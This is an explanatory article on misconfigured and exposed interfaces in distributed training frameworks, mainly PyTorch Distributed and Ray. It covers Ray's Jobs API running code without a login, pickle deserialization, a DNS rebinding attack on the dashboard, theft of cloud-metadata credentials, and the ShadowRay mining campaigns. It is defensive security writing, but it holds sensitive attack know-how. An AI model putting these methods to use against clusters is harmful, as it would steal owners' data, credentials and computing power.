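# Misconfiguration and exposed interfaces in distributed training frameworks: Ray, PyTorch Distributed and Horovod

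## How a distributed training job communicates and what it assumes about the network

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on several computers at once. Specialized software starts the processes on each computer, connects them and carries the numbers they exchange. Three open-source frameworks do much of this work. PyTorch Distributed is the part of the PyTorch machine-learning library that links processes across machines. Ray runs any kind of Python program on a cluster, a group of networked machines that run one job or a shared pool of jobs. Horovod, which Uber released in 2017, adds multi-machine training to programs written with PyTorch, TensorFlow and similar libraries. All three rely, to differing degrees, on the network to keep outsiders out, so one mistake in the network's settings can let an outsider run programs on the cluster, copy the model and its data,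 or use the processors for something else.

Engineers split training across machines because a single machine has too little memory or would take too long. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100, a common data-center processor, holds 80. Training takes several times more memory than the parameters alone, because it also produces a gradient (a correction for every parameter) and keeps running averages of past corrections. A smaller model may fit on one processor but still take months to train, so engineers divide the data, for example by having four machines each process a quarter of it.

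### One job on four machines

Suppose a model fits on one graphics processor (GPU) and a team has four machines with one GPU each. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.

To begin a PyTorch job, someone has to start the same program, torchrun, four times, once on each machine. PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* (2026) instructs users to give it identical arguments on every machine. On a shared cluster, a job manager such as Slurm, which allots machines to waiting jobs, usually starts torchrun through its own program-launching service on each machine. Any login check on that service is part of the job manager, not PyTorch. Each copy of torchrun then runs an agent, which creates the worker process that does the training and restarts it after a failure.

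At this point, none of the four agents has any information about the others. Their arguments include the address of one machine, and they all connect to it, by default on port 29400 (a port is a numbered entry point where a program waits for connections). This begins the rendezvous, in which the processes of a job find each other and agree on their numbering through a small shared table of names and values, called a store. According to PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), a reference page last updated in June 2026, each process ends up with access to the store, its own number (its rank), and the total number of processes. Here the ranks run from 0 to 3.

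The arguments also include a job identifier, which keeps the machines of one job apart from those of another. It is a label and is of little use as a password. In a sample script from the cloud provider Crusoe's support article *How to troubleshoot Rendezvous socket timeouts when starting distributed PyTorch jobs*, the identifier is simply Slurm's job number. Yet if the team allowed the number of machines to vary, a new machine joining the rendezvous makes the agents stop every worker, form a new group and start again with new ranks. PyTorch also warns that separate jobs on one host need different ports, because they may otherwise accidentally merge into one.

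The workers also need their own store, on the machine with rank 0, where they post the addresses that others use to reach them. PyTorch usually uses TCPStore for this. Its conventional port is 29500, according to a note on the PyTorch code change *Revise distributed run script*.

A program that waits for connections must choose which of the machine's network addresses to listen on, called the binding address. If it binds to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, it accepts connections only from the machine itself. If it binds to an internal address, it accepts them from the local network, and 0.0.0.0 stands for every network interface the machine has. PyTorch's TCPStore listens on all interfaces, whatever address the operator supplies. According to *CVE-2025-47277 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, passed the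 store a private address so that only a private network could reach it, but PyTorch used that address only on the connecting side. Version 0.8.5 of vLLM forces the store onto the private interface. In a forum thread titled *Why does torchrun change localhost to host IP for master_addr?*, a user who had specified the loopback address for a single-machine run found that torchrun had substituted the machine's network address and a different port.

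So far the machines have exchanged only control traffic, the messages that start, place and coordinate work. Training traffic begins once all four workers have joined. Each worker *i* computes a gradient *g*ᵢ on its own data, and an operation called all-reduce gives every worker the sum of all four. Division by four yields the average, and in the simplest form of training each worker then updates its parameters *w* with a step size η:

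*w* ← *w* − η · (*g*₀ + *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃) / 4

The copies of the model start out equal and all apply the same correction, so they stay equal without the machines sending the full model to each other after each step. Sharing the correction also spreads errors. If one machine's contribution is off by *e*, the correction on all four machines is off by *e*/4, and the average alone does not reveal which contribution was wrong.

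On Nvidia GPUs, a library called NCCL carries these numbers. It opens ports on each machine from the range that Linux sets aside for temporary connections, as NVIDIA's *Networking Troubleshooting* explains, and selects the network interfaces automatically. Loopback is not normally among them, according to AMD's *Environment Variables*, the settings guide for AMD's counterpart to NCCL. Some of the connections open with a 64-bit "magic value". This value has a built-in default, and AMD recommends a shared value for each job only to reduce accidental cross-talk between jobs, so it is not meant as a secret. The example value is again the Slurm job number.

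If the team runs its workers under Ray, it gets a status page by default, the Ray Dashboard, which a plain PyTorch job can do without. One machine becomes the head node, which coordinates the cluster, and the other three become worker nodes. By default, the head node uses port 6379 for Ray's coordination server, 10001 for programs that connect from elsewhere, and 8265 for the dashboard. Worker processes on every machine use ports between 10002 and 19999, and the configuration guide advises operators to open the whole range between the machines. A sample setup in Ray's documentation for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, binds the dashboard to 0.0.0.0. Ray's job interface shares the dashboard's port, so a request to that port can start a program as well as display one.

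| Connection | Who listens | Binding address and usual port | What a message can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Job manager's service on each machine | Depends on the job manager | The start of a program |
| Rendezvous | Agent on one chosen machine | All interfaces, 29400 | Entry of a new member; in jobs of variable size, a restart of all workers |
| Job store | Process on the rank 0 machine | All interfaces, 29500 by convention | A change to the records through which workers find each other |
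| Gradient exchange | Every worker process | Interfaces that NCCL selects; temporary ports | A change to the average that every copy applies |
| Ray Dashboard | Head node | The operator's choice (0.0.0.0 in the Kubernetes sample), 8265 | A view of the cluster, or the start of a program |

### Pickle and received code

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the text that accompanied version 2.6.0, contains a much blunter warning than the middle rows of the table: anyone who gets onto the network can run any program there, with all the rights of the account that started the PyTorch job. This is called remote code execution, and one common way a harmless-looking message can cause it is through pickle.

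Pickle is Python's format for storing objects. Because some Python objects take work to rebuild, a pickle contains instructions as well as data, and the receiving program follows them to turn the bytes back into objects, a step called deserialization. An instruction can tell the program to look up a function by name and call it with given arguments. Whoever made the pickle chose that function, so loading a pickle from a stranger lets the stranger run code in the receiving program. Checking the resulting object doesn't prevent this, because the function is called during loading, before the object is finished.

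All-reduce on arrays of numbers does not need pickle. PyTorch also offers functions that use pickle to send arbitrary Python objects between workers, such as settings or lists of file names. It attaches the same warning to each of these functions and advises users to call them only with data they trust. In the vLLM case, the vulnerability was in the exchange of control messages, which was separate from the path that carried numbers between GPUs. NVD lists the weakness as deserialization of untrusted data.

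Ray goes further and deliberately sends functions between machines. A researcher writes a function on a laptop and Ray sends it to whichever machine has a free processor, which takes far less network traffic than copying terabytes of data to the laptop. Ordinary pickle stores a function only as a name, so the receiver must already have the code. Ray uses an extended version, cloudpickle, that can also pack the function's body. Ray's *Security* page describes the product as a framework to run arbitrary code across a cluster, and adds that Ray does not differentiate between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence). Running submitted code is Ray's purpose, so a patch can't remove that ability as it could in a web shop that mistakenly ran code typed into its search box. Any protection therefore has to limit who may send code and what the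 code can reach once it runs.

### Authentication, authorization and encryption

Authentication checks who is making a request, authorization decides what an identified requester may do, and encryption makes the traffic unreadable to anyone who intercepts it. The four-machine job could have any two of these without the third, although people often speak of a "secure connection" as if it included all three.

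Suppose the job store encrypts every message and has an authorization rule that only rank 0 may delete entries. Without authentication, the store can't verify that a caller is rank 0, so a stranger can claim to be rank 0 and delete entries over an encrypted connection.

Ray supports TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting a connection and verifying its endpoints, but leaves it off by default. When operators turn it on, a machine needs valid credentials to connect to the head node, and the data travels encrypted. Even then, Ray has no access controls for individual developers on a cluster and does not try to isolate their jobs from each other. A student with permission to run a small test could therefore interfere with the four-machine job on the same cluster.

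If a team uses passwords and careful permissions but leaves its traffic unencrypted, a machine on the path between two workers can read the gradients. It can also read the passwords, after which the authentication offers little protection.

By default, PyTorch's distributed components provide no authentication, authorization or encryption. PyTorch's policy explicitly mentions only a missing "authorization protocol" and unencrypted messages, but it also states that the components accept connections from anywhere, so nothing checks identity either.

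### The trusted network assumption

Instead of making these checks, the frameworks rely on the trusted network assumption, which is that everyone who can reach a framework's ports has permission to use it. PyTorch's developers write that the distributed features are for internal communication only, and Ray is designed to run trusted code on a safe network. vLLM's multi-machine mode builds on PyTorch, and its developers repeat PyTorch's warnings and recommend a dedicated, isolated network.

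PyTorch's stated reason is performance. This is a plausible reason to leave training traffic unencrypted, because workers exchange gradients at every step, often thousands of times an hour, and GPUs sit idle while they wait for the network. Ray reports that TLS adds a large overhead to small workloads and a relatively smaller one to large workloads. Performance is a much weaker reason for the lack of a login on the rendezvous and the store, which handle control traffic. Four machines meet at the rendezvous only once, at launch, and checking a shared secret then would add milliseconds to a job that runs for days.

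Simplicity explains that better, although neither project explicitly gives it as a reason. Ray describes its dashboard, job interface and remote client as services that improve the developer's experience, which they do partly by working immediately. Setting up TLS takes more work. The operator has to create a certificate authority (the party that vouches for each machine's identity), generate a key and a certificate for the head node and every worker, and set four environment variables on each. In Ray's example, a connection to the right machine fails because the certificate lists the machine's full name and the command used a short one. When machines join and leave a cluster every hour, a researcher with a deadline has a strong incentive to skip these steps.

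### How the assumption fails

The assumption is reasonable when one team uses four machines on a closed network. But the framework neither controls nor checks the settings that determine whether the network is closed.

A cloud provider's firewall is often the outermost of these. Google Cloud blocks all incoming traffic to a machine unless a rule allows it, so on a newly created network the four machines cannot reach each other until somebody writes a rule. If the rule names no source, Google fills in 0.0.0.0/0, which means any IPv4 address. If it names no ports, it covers all of them, and if it names no target, it covers every machine on the network. NVIDIA's sample rule for NCCL on Google Cloud, for example, opens about a thousand ports and gives a destination range but no source, so by Google's defaults it admits traffic from any IPv4 address.

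The sample rule does no harm on a cluster whose machines have only internal addresses, because an outsider has no route to them. Head nodes are the most likely to have external addresses, because someone wants to view the dashboard from home. Closing the rule later only partly solves the problem, since Google Cloud applies the change to new connections and lets existing ones continue, including an intruder's.

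Containers add a second binding address. A container packages a program with everything it needs and gives it a private network inside the host machine. A dashboard inside a container usually has to listen on 0.0.0.0 because even the host can't reach the container's own loopback. This exposes little until the operator publishes the port so that people outside the container can use it. According to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*, a published port listens on all of the host's addresses unless the operator names one. The guide calls this "insecure by default". Putting 127.0.0.1 in front of the port number restricts access to the host, although before Docker 28.0.0 other machines on the same network switch could still reach the port.

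Docker writes its own firewall rules, so the host firewall may not block traffic to a container's published ports, even if operators believe it does. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, demonstrated this by setting a Linux firewall to deny all incoming traffic and then starting a web server in a container with a published port. Outside traffic still reached the server. Docker Engine 28 tightened access to unpublished ports but left published ports unchanged. A cloud firewall still applies because it sits outside the machine, so a cluster becomes reachable from the internet this way only if the cloud firewall is open too.

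Blocking outside access does not protect a training job from people and programs already inside the network. Google's default network has a rule that lets its machines connect to each other on every TCP port. An intruder who has broken into a neglected web server on that network can therefore reach the training job's rendezvous, store and dashboard without exploiting a flaw in Ray or PyTorch. Colleagues can also cause trouble by accident, as when two jobs merge because they share a port. Ray's guidance is to run each workload that needs isolation in its own cluster, which costs more because workloads in one cluster cannot use idle processors in another.

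### CVE, CVSS and the KEV catalog

Researchers who find these weaknesses usually report them to CVE, the public catalogue that gives each software vulnerability a number and can label an entry disputed or rejected. The CVSS scoring system rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The KEV catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains, lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

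OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes remote code execution through deserialization in PyTorch's RemoteModule, a feature for running part of a model on another machine. Its severity score is 9.8 because an attacker can work over the network and needs neither an account nor any action by a user. According to the record, several parties dispute the entry because they say PyTorch intends this behavior. The score is based on an attacker who can reach the port, which the trusted network assumption rules out.

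Security scanners can keep reporting a vulnerability after its catalogue entry has been rejected. In a developers' forum thread, *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user had upgraded PyTorch from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because a commercial scanner reported remote code execution in its distributed features, but the scanner gave the same report again. The most likely match a respondent could find was CVE-2024-5480, which the catalogue had already rejected.

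## How Ray accepts and runs code from anyone who can reach it

Ray accepts work through several ports. Before version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, it had no login for the people and programs submitting work, so anyone who could connect to the right port could start a program on the cluster. Newer versions have a login token, but operators must turn it on.

### From HTTP request to running process

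The head node runs the services that people outside the cluster normally use. One is the dashboard, a web server. Programs submit, list and delete jobs through the Jobs API, a set of addresses on that server. Ray Client is a separate service that lets someone write Python on a laptop and have the cluster execute it line by line. The Global Control Service, Ray's coordination server, keeps track of the cluster's machines and jobs. Every machine also runs a dashboard agent with its own port. Most traffic between these parts uses gRPC, which lets one program call functions in another over a network.

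| Part | Machine | Default port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Control Service | Head node | 6379 | Keeps the state of the cluster |
| Dashboard and Jobs API | Head node | 8265 | Shows status pages; accepts, lists and deletes jobs |
| Ray Client server | Head node | 10001 | Runs code interactively for a remote computer |
| Dashboard agent | Every machine | 52365 | Reports on its machine; also accepts job requests |
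| Worker processes | Every machine | 10002–19999 | Run functions and exchange results |

Suppose a researcher wants to run a script on the four-machine cluster. The researcher's laptop sends an HTTP request, the kind a browser sends when someone submits a form, to port 8265 on the head node. The request contains the command to run, which Ray calls the entrypoint, along with a name for the job, the software it needs and the number of processors to reserve. The entrypoint can be any command the operating system accepts, including one unrelated to Python. If the job needs files from the laptop, Ray's Python toolkit first packs their directory into an archive and uploads it unless the cluster already has a copy.

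The dashboard's server passes the request to the Jobs API, which records the job as pending and returns the job's identifier. Ray then starts the entrypoint as an ordinary process, by default on the head node and with the permissions of the account that runs Ray. If the entrypoint is a Ray script, it connects to the cluster and sends functions to worker processes, which may be on any of the four machines. Their output goes to the job's log, where each line includes the function's name and the process ID. The laptop retrieves the log with another request to port 8265.

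Bishop Fox (2023), a security-testing company, followed these steps on Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 with a job that printed the machine's list of user accounts. The list appeared in the log, and Ray never required a password, key or token. A similar test through Ray Client on port 10001 gave the same result. Bryce Bearchell, an independent researcher, reported another variant through port 52365, so an operator who closed only the dashboard's port would have left two other ports open to attack.

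A login check should run before a request reaches the Jobs API. The server would look for a secret in the request's headers (the lines of information that precede its contents) and reject the request if the secret was missing or wrong. Ray did have a check at this point, but it was meant to block web browsers, so it only read the header in which a program identifies its own type and let every other kind of program through.

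Ray's optional TLS did not protect the Jobs API, because it covers gRPC connections and jobs arrive over HTTP. Operators could also set a password for Redis, a database in which Ray can keep the cluster's state, but that password protects only the database. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Ray package*, Ray versions before 2.43.0 wrote the password to ordinary log files if the operator passed it as an argument.

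Ray's documentation warns that the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client give complete access to the cluster and the machines it runs on. It also notes that Ray uses cloudpickle extensively to move Python objects around, so a stranger who reaches the internal ports may be able to run code without using the Jobs API.

### Five flaws from late 2023

On August 28, 2023, Bishop Fox notified Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, of three flaws. Bishop Fox allowed 90 days before publication, and near the end of that period it learned that Protect AI, which runs the bug-reporting platform huntr, had already reported two of them. A researcher had sent one of these two to Protect AI in July 2022, about sixteen months before it became public. Oligo Security counts five flaws in total that Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex disclosed around the same time.

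| CVE entry | Where the flaw was | What a caller without a login could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | A parameter of the processor profiler | Run operating-system commands on the dashboard's machine | Fixed in 2.8.1 |
| CVE-2023-6020 | The directory of static web files | Read any file on the server | Fixed in 2.8.1 |
| CVE-2023-6021 | The log viewer | Read any file open to the dashboard's account | Fixed in 2.8.1 |
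| CVE-2023-48023 | The log proxy | Make the dashboard fetch any web address | Fixed in 2.8.1 |
| CVE-2023-48022 | The Jobs API and Ray Client | Submit and delete jobs, and so run any code | Left as designed |

The profiler flaw was a command injection, in which a program pastes text from a request into a command without checking it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-519* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.8. The static-file flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2023-6020* (2023), needed no login either.

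The log viewer accepted the path of any file where it expected the name of a log. The request also had to include the identifier of a machine in the cluster, but the dashboard showed those identifiers to every visitor. Bishop Fox used the flaw to read the head node's private SSH key for logging in to all the other machines, which was enough to take over the whole cluster.

The log proxy gave access to the owner's cloud account. It was meant to fetch logs from other machines for display, but it accepted any web address. Machines rented from Amazon's cloud can reach an internal address, the metadata service, where their programs can pick up temporary credentials. Outsiders can't reach this address directly, so Bishop Fox had the dashboard fetch it and received credentials that were valid for about six and a half hours. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, these credentials gave full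 rights over the account's rented machines and file storage. The testers used them to change an existing machine's start-up settings so that it connected back to them when it next started, which gave them full administrator rights on it. An attacker could also have used the proxy to make traffic to third parties appear to come from the victim.

On November 30, Anyscale announced in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that four of the five CVEs had fixes. Anyscale said two of those fixes were already in version 2.8, but Bishop Fox still listed 2.8.0 as affected. Version 2.8.1 is the first release safe from all four.

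Anyscale called the four flaws "bugs" because it believed they gave an attacker nothing new, since anyone who can send the dashboard a request can also submit a job that does the same thing. This is correct for a fully open dashboard, where a job can read the SSH key or query the metadata service without the log viewer or the proxy. The argument is less convincing for a cluster behind a filter that lets visitors view logs but blocks job submission. There, the flaws would have let a visitor who was only allowed to view logs take over the cluster.

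The other flaws added little because of the fifth, the missing login. OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) scores CVE-2023-48022 at 9.8, but Anyscale disputes that it is a vulnerability. The company had considered a login and decided against it, fearing that users would rely on it and neglect to isolate their clusters. It still promised to add one in a future release, but took two more years to do so. In the meantime, someone filed a separate report of code execution in versions 2.9.3 to 2.40.0, and the catalogue's maintainers withdrew it as a duplicate of CVE-2023-48022. The original entry names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, which may have led some readers to assume that later versions were safe.

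Bishop Fox first published CVE-2023-48022 and CVE-2023-48023 with their numbers swapped. It corrected them on December 4, 2023, but early articles may still contain the error.

### Templates that opened the dashboard

When someone starts Ray directly on a machine, the dashboard binds to the loopback address by default. Many teams instead copy a template, a set of configuration files that creates the machines or containers, installs Ray and starts it with settings someone else chose.

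Oligo Security found that several widely used templates bound Ray's dashboard to 0.0.0.0, including Ray's official guide for Kubernetes and KubeRay, the software that creates and manages Ray clusters there. Inside a container, that setting is usually necessary and exposes little by itself. But Oligo also found ready-made projects on GitHub that used this setting and also forwarded the dashboard's port on all of the host's addresses. If the cloud firewall is open, this exposes the dashboard to the internet even though the owner never entered a network address.

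Owners had little chance of noticing this. The dashboard looks like a monitoring page and gives no sign that the same port also starts programs. Industry experts who discussed the problem with Oligo's researchers had not known that the dashboard contained a Jobs API. Some of the GitHub templates also installed Ray versions between 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so anyone who used them after the four flaws were fixed still got those flaws, along with the missing login.

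Ray's official container image had about five million downloads by late 2023, so its default settings may have spread widely, but the download count doesn't measure how many of those copies were ever reachable from outside. In the campaigns that Oligo named ShadowRay, attackers found large numbers of exposed dashboards.

Almost three years later, a post on Anyscale's blog, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), still recommends searching for the 0.0.0.0 setting in cluster configurations, container images and Helm charts (packaged templates for Kubernetes). Saglam adds that old versions of Ray also survive in places teams seldom check, such as images used for automated testing and notebook environments that stay up for months.

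### How a web page could reach Ray on a laptop

A developer who tests Ray on a laptop, with the dashboard on loopback, may still be exposed through their web browser. Other computers can't connect to the dashboard, but the browser can, and it runs code from the websites the developer visits.

Ray's developers had anticipated this problem. Browsers identify themselves in a User-Agent header, which begins with "Mozilla" in all common browsers. Ray rejected requests with such a header if they used POST or PUT, the HTTP methods for sending data to a server. Submitting a job uses POST, so a script on a web page could not submit one. In a code comment, the developers called the check "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass", because they believed that scripts on a page could not change the header.

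That belief was wrong for Firefox and Safari. Both follow the specification for fetch, the function scripts use to send requests, which lets a script choose its own User-Agent. A script in either browser could therefore replace the usual text with any other word, and Ray would treat the request as coming from an ordinary program. Chrome does not apply the change. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), which reproduces the Ray project's advisory, attributes this to a bug that happened to protect Chrome's users.

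An attacker who got past Ray's filter still faced the browser's same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port from which a page came. A script can communicate freely with its own origin, but the browser restricts what it may send to any other and what it may read in return. If a script tries to send another origin a request with an altered header, the browser first sends that server a brief inquiry and drops the request unless the reply allows it. A page from the attacker's site has a different origin from Ray on the laptop, so the browser would not deliver a request that the script had disguised in this way.

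DNS rebinding removes this barrier. DNS is the system that translates host names into numerical network addresses, and browsers define an origin by the name, whatever number is behind it. An attacker who owns a host name also decides where it leads, and can change the answer while a page is open:

1. The developer opens the attacker's page, or a page with the attacker's advertisement in it. DNS gives the address of the attacker's server, and the browser loads a script from there. The server uses port 8265, like Ray, because the port is part of the origin.
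2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the same name leads to 127.0.0.1, the laptop itself.
3. The script sends a request to its own host name. The browser looks up the name again, receives the new address and connects to Ray on the laptop.
4. The name and port have not changed, so the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site. It sends the request with the altered User-Agent, Ray's filter lets it through, and the Jobs API starts the command it contains.

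A researcher at Oligo first suggested the User-Agent trick. Another researcher, then at the security company Socket, added DNS rebinding and built a demonstration that opened the calculator on the victim's computer, though it sometimes took several attempts. The second researcher reported success on Apple computers on several home networks around Seattle, and expected some corporate networks, though probably not many, to block DNS rebinding.

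The changed DNS record could also point to another machine on the developer's network. If a company runs a Ray cluster that only its own offices can reach, a web page could submit a job to it through the browser of an employee on that network. A firewall against outside connections doesn't prevent this, because the connection comes from a computer the company trusts.

Saglam recommends binding Ray to loopback on laptops because a dashboard on all interfaces is open to the rest of an office or home network. This is sound advice, but a developer who followed it and kept an old version of Ray would still have been vulnerable to CVE-2025-62593, because in the attack Saglam describes, the browser connects to the laptop's own loopback address. That description fits poorly with Saglam's claim that being open to the local network is "the exact position" from which attackers exploited the vulnerability.

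Severity ratings differ slightly. NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* lists GitHub's score of 9.4 under the latest version of CVSS, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) lists 9.6 under the older version 3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates the flaw Important, one level below Critical, because an attack requires both DNS rebinding and some action by the user. That seems reasonable for a single developer, who must be running Ray while a page carrying the attack stays open in Firefox or Safari for long enough. But the action can be as small as loading a page with a malicious advertisement, and an attacker can show an advertisement to many developers.

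Ray 2.52.0 replaced the User-Agent test with controls based on the request's origin. Browsers add an Origin header to such requests, which contains the page's host name and cannot be changed by scripts. After DNS rebinding, the header still contains the attacker's host name, so a server that checks it can recognize the request. The login token introduced in the same version would also defeat the attack, because the script cannot read or guess it. Browser makers have also begun to block the attack, 19 years after DNS rebinding became known. Chrome now has a feature called Local Network Access for this purpose, but an earlier attempt, Private Network Access, was withdrawn, and the Ray project advises users not to rely on browsers for protection.

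### Exploitation and the KEV listing

Two days after the advisory came out, CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* listed a proof of concept but no known attacks. CISA also judged that attackers could not easily automate the exploit. On August 17, 2026, it added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog and gave federal civilian agencies until August 20 to fix it. Directive BOD 26-04 allows this three-day deadline for vulnerabilities that CISA considers especially risky.

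The public knows very little about the attacks behind that decision. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that CISA does not publish details of exploitation, and Saglam, who calls the listing accurate, does not describe any attack. Neither the number of victims nor the name of any attacker is public. It is also unclear whether the attackers used web pages. The old filter rejected only requests that looked like a browser's, so someone who found an open dashboard on the internet could submit a job from an ordinary program without DNS rebinding. An outside observer could easily mistake such an attack for exploitation of CVE-2025-62593, since both end with an unauthorized job in the Jobs API.

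Upgrading Ray stops the browser attack, but an upgraded cluster with an open port and no token still runs jobs for anyone who sends them from an ordinary program. Saglam's statement that for users of earlier versions "upgrading is the entire remediation" therefore applies only to the browser attack. A separate CVE entry from 2025, in GitLab's list of Ray advisories, covers Ray's default of not requiring a token. Anyscale says it is working toward turning the token on by default.

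### New advisories in 2026

The browser filter had another gap because it covered only POST and PUT requests, not DELETE, the HTTP method for removing things. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026) explains, a web page could use DNS rebinding, or a position on the same network, to delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the component that runs finished models and answers requests to them. The entry is dated February 20, 2026, and version 2.54.0 contains the fix. The flaw's score of 5.9 is much lower than the earlier flaw's because an attacker could interrupt work but not run code or read data. According to the summary, the attack needs no user interaction, but the score assumes some, presumably the visit to the page. When a filter lists forbidden kinds of request, the developers have to think of every kind. A required token would have covered DELETE and all other requests.

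A more serious flaw from 2026 involves data files rather than Ray's ports. Training data often comes in Parquet files, a format for large tables, which Python programs commonly read with the PyArrow library. Ray Data, the part of Ray that loads and prepares data, adds several column types to PyArrow, for example for arrays of numbers. When PyArrow finds one of these types in a file, it passes the accompanying description to Ray's code, which loaded it with cloudpickle. Whoever made the file could therefore run code on the machine that opened it. According to GitLab, this happens while PyArrow is still working out which columns the table has, before it reads any rows, so a program that checks the rows for suspicious content runs too late to prevent it.

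Kodem's *ray vulnerabilities* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-41486, with high severity. Ray's developers had fixed a related problem in an older mechanism for custom types in May 2024. A closed network gives only partial protection because the team itself brings the file in, perhaps by downloading a public dataset. The network can still limit where the attacker's code connects afterward.

Some identifiers from 2026 refer to much older flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32981* describes a flaw that let visitors read files through the dashboard's static file handling. It closely resembles CVE-2023-6020 and was fixed in Ray 2.8.1 in 2023. OSV's record of the older profiler flaw also dates from June 2026. A team that runs a current version and sees one of these identifiers in a scanner's report should check which versions are affected rather than rely on the year.

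### Viewer access in Google's hosted Ray

Some companies rent Ray as a service and leave the network settings to the provider. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine learning platform, users must log in before they can see a Ray cluster. On January 15, 2026, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber reported in *Double Agent* a weakness in what users are allowed to do after they log in.

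Google Cloud controls access through roles, which are bundles of permissions. The Vertex AI Viewer role is meant to be read-only. It lets users list a project's persistent resources, which include Ray clusters, and retrieve information about them. Shparaga and Hasson found that these two permissions were enough to get a command line on a cluster's head node. Google's web console showed Viewers a link to an interactive shell with root rights, the unrestricted rights of a Linux administrator. From that shell, a user can run code across the whole cluster.

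The head node also gave access to resources outside the cluster. Google automatically attaches a service agent to it, an account that Google manages so that its services can work inside a customer's project. With root rights, the researchers could retrieve the agent's access token from the metadata service, the same kind of internal address that Bishop Fox had reached through the log proxy on Amazon's cloud. The agent's role includes permission to create access tokens for other accounts, which could have led to control of much more. In the researchers' tests, the token's limited scope blocked such operations, but they could still read and write storage buckets, logs and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A user with read-only access could therefore have changed the data on which a company trained its models.

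Google replied that the service was "working as intended", but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. The configuration was still the default at the time of publication. Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to check who holds the Viewer role, and to give the two permissions only to people who need the cluster's computing power.

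## Attacks on exposed Ray clusters from 2023 to 2026

Attackers have run their own programs on other people's Ray clusters since at least September 2023, usually to mine cryptocurrency. Miners earn coins by doing calculations for a digital currency's network, and an attacker keeps the coins while the cluster's owner pays for the electricity or rented machines. Most of the known attacks needed only CVE-2023-48022, the missing login in front of the Jobs API, to get in. Security companies have described three campaigns in some detail: ShadowRay in March 2024, ShadowRay 2.0 in November 2025, and an operation with a toolkit called SANSAR in November 2026.

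### ShadowRay

In March 2024, Oligo Security announced that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters, whose owners included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. It also reported thousands of compromised servers, which may be the number of machines in those clusters. Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay because many security scanners skip disputed CVE entries and so never warned the owners about the missing login.

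Much of the evidence came from Ray's dashboard, which shows the history of submitted jobs to any visitor, so the researchers could read what the attackers had run. The oldest attack they found dates from September 5, 2023. It opened a reverse shell, in which the compromised machine connects to the attacker, who can then run commands on it. This is more reliable than logging in from outside because firewalls that block incoming connections often allow outgoing ones. The first miner Oligo noticed appeared on February 21, 2024.

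September 5 was eight days after Bishop Fox had privately notified Anyscale and almost three months before Anyscale's public statement. An attacker would not have needed a leaked copy of the report, because Ray's documentation explained how to submit jobs. Anyone who had read it and found an open dashboard knew enough to run a program there.

The attackers installed several miners, including XMRig, a common open-source program, and a Java program for a currency called Zephyr. Some copies of XMRig ran only in memory, leaving no file on the disk for a virus scanner to find. Miners usually join a pool, which combines its members' work and shares the coins. The command that started one miner included the attacker's user name, and Oligo found the account on the pool's public leaderboard, ranked 148th of 3,216, in the top 5 percent.

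The attackers used Interactsh, a free tool that security testers also use, to find out which machines had run their code. Their job made the cluster look up a particular host name, and Interactsh then sent them the machine's address. They disguised this code with a simple encoding. On some machines they also downloaded a script meant to give them root privileges. When Oligo submitted that script to VirusTotal, none of the 59 antivirus programs that scanned it flagged it.

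Oligo saw enough similarities between the clusters to suspect that the same people, probably members of an established hacking group, had attacked many of them, but it identified no one. *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the campaign as C0045. The entry relies entirely on Oligo's account, so it is not independent confirmation. It gives March 2024 as the date the campaign was last seen, but that is the month Oligo published its findings.

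Oligo called ShadowRay the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in modern AI infrastructure. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a vulnerability, because attackers had already mined cryptocurrency on exposed installations of Kubeflow, a machine-learning system for Kubernetes, in 2020.

### Passwords and tokens on the clusters

A training job often needs to read from a database, download a model and save its results in cloud storage. Teams commonly supply the passwords and access tokens for these services as environment variables, which are named settings that a process receives when it starts. An attacker's job running under the same account can usually read them. Oligo Security found secrets for a wide range of services on the compromised clusters, many of which ran with root privileges.

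| Secret within the attackers' reach | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|
| Production database passwords | Copy the database; on some machines, also change or encrypt it |
| Private SSH keys | Log in to other machines built from the same template |
| Cloud credentials | Reach customer data, source code and other secrets in the owner's account |
| Administrator access to Kubernetes | Take over other programs in the same Kubernetes cluster |
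| OpenAI tokens | Use up the owner's paid credit |
| Hugging Face tokens | Replace models in the owner's collection on this model-sharing site |
| Stripe tokens | Take money through the owner's payment account |
| Slack tokens | Read company messages or post new ones |

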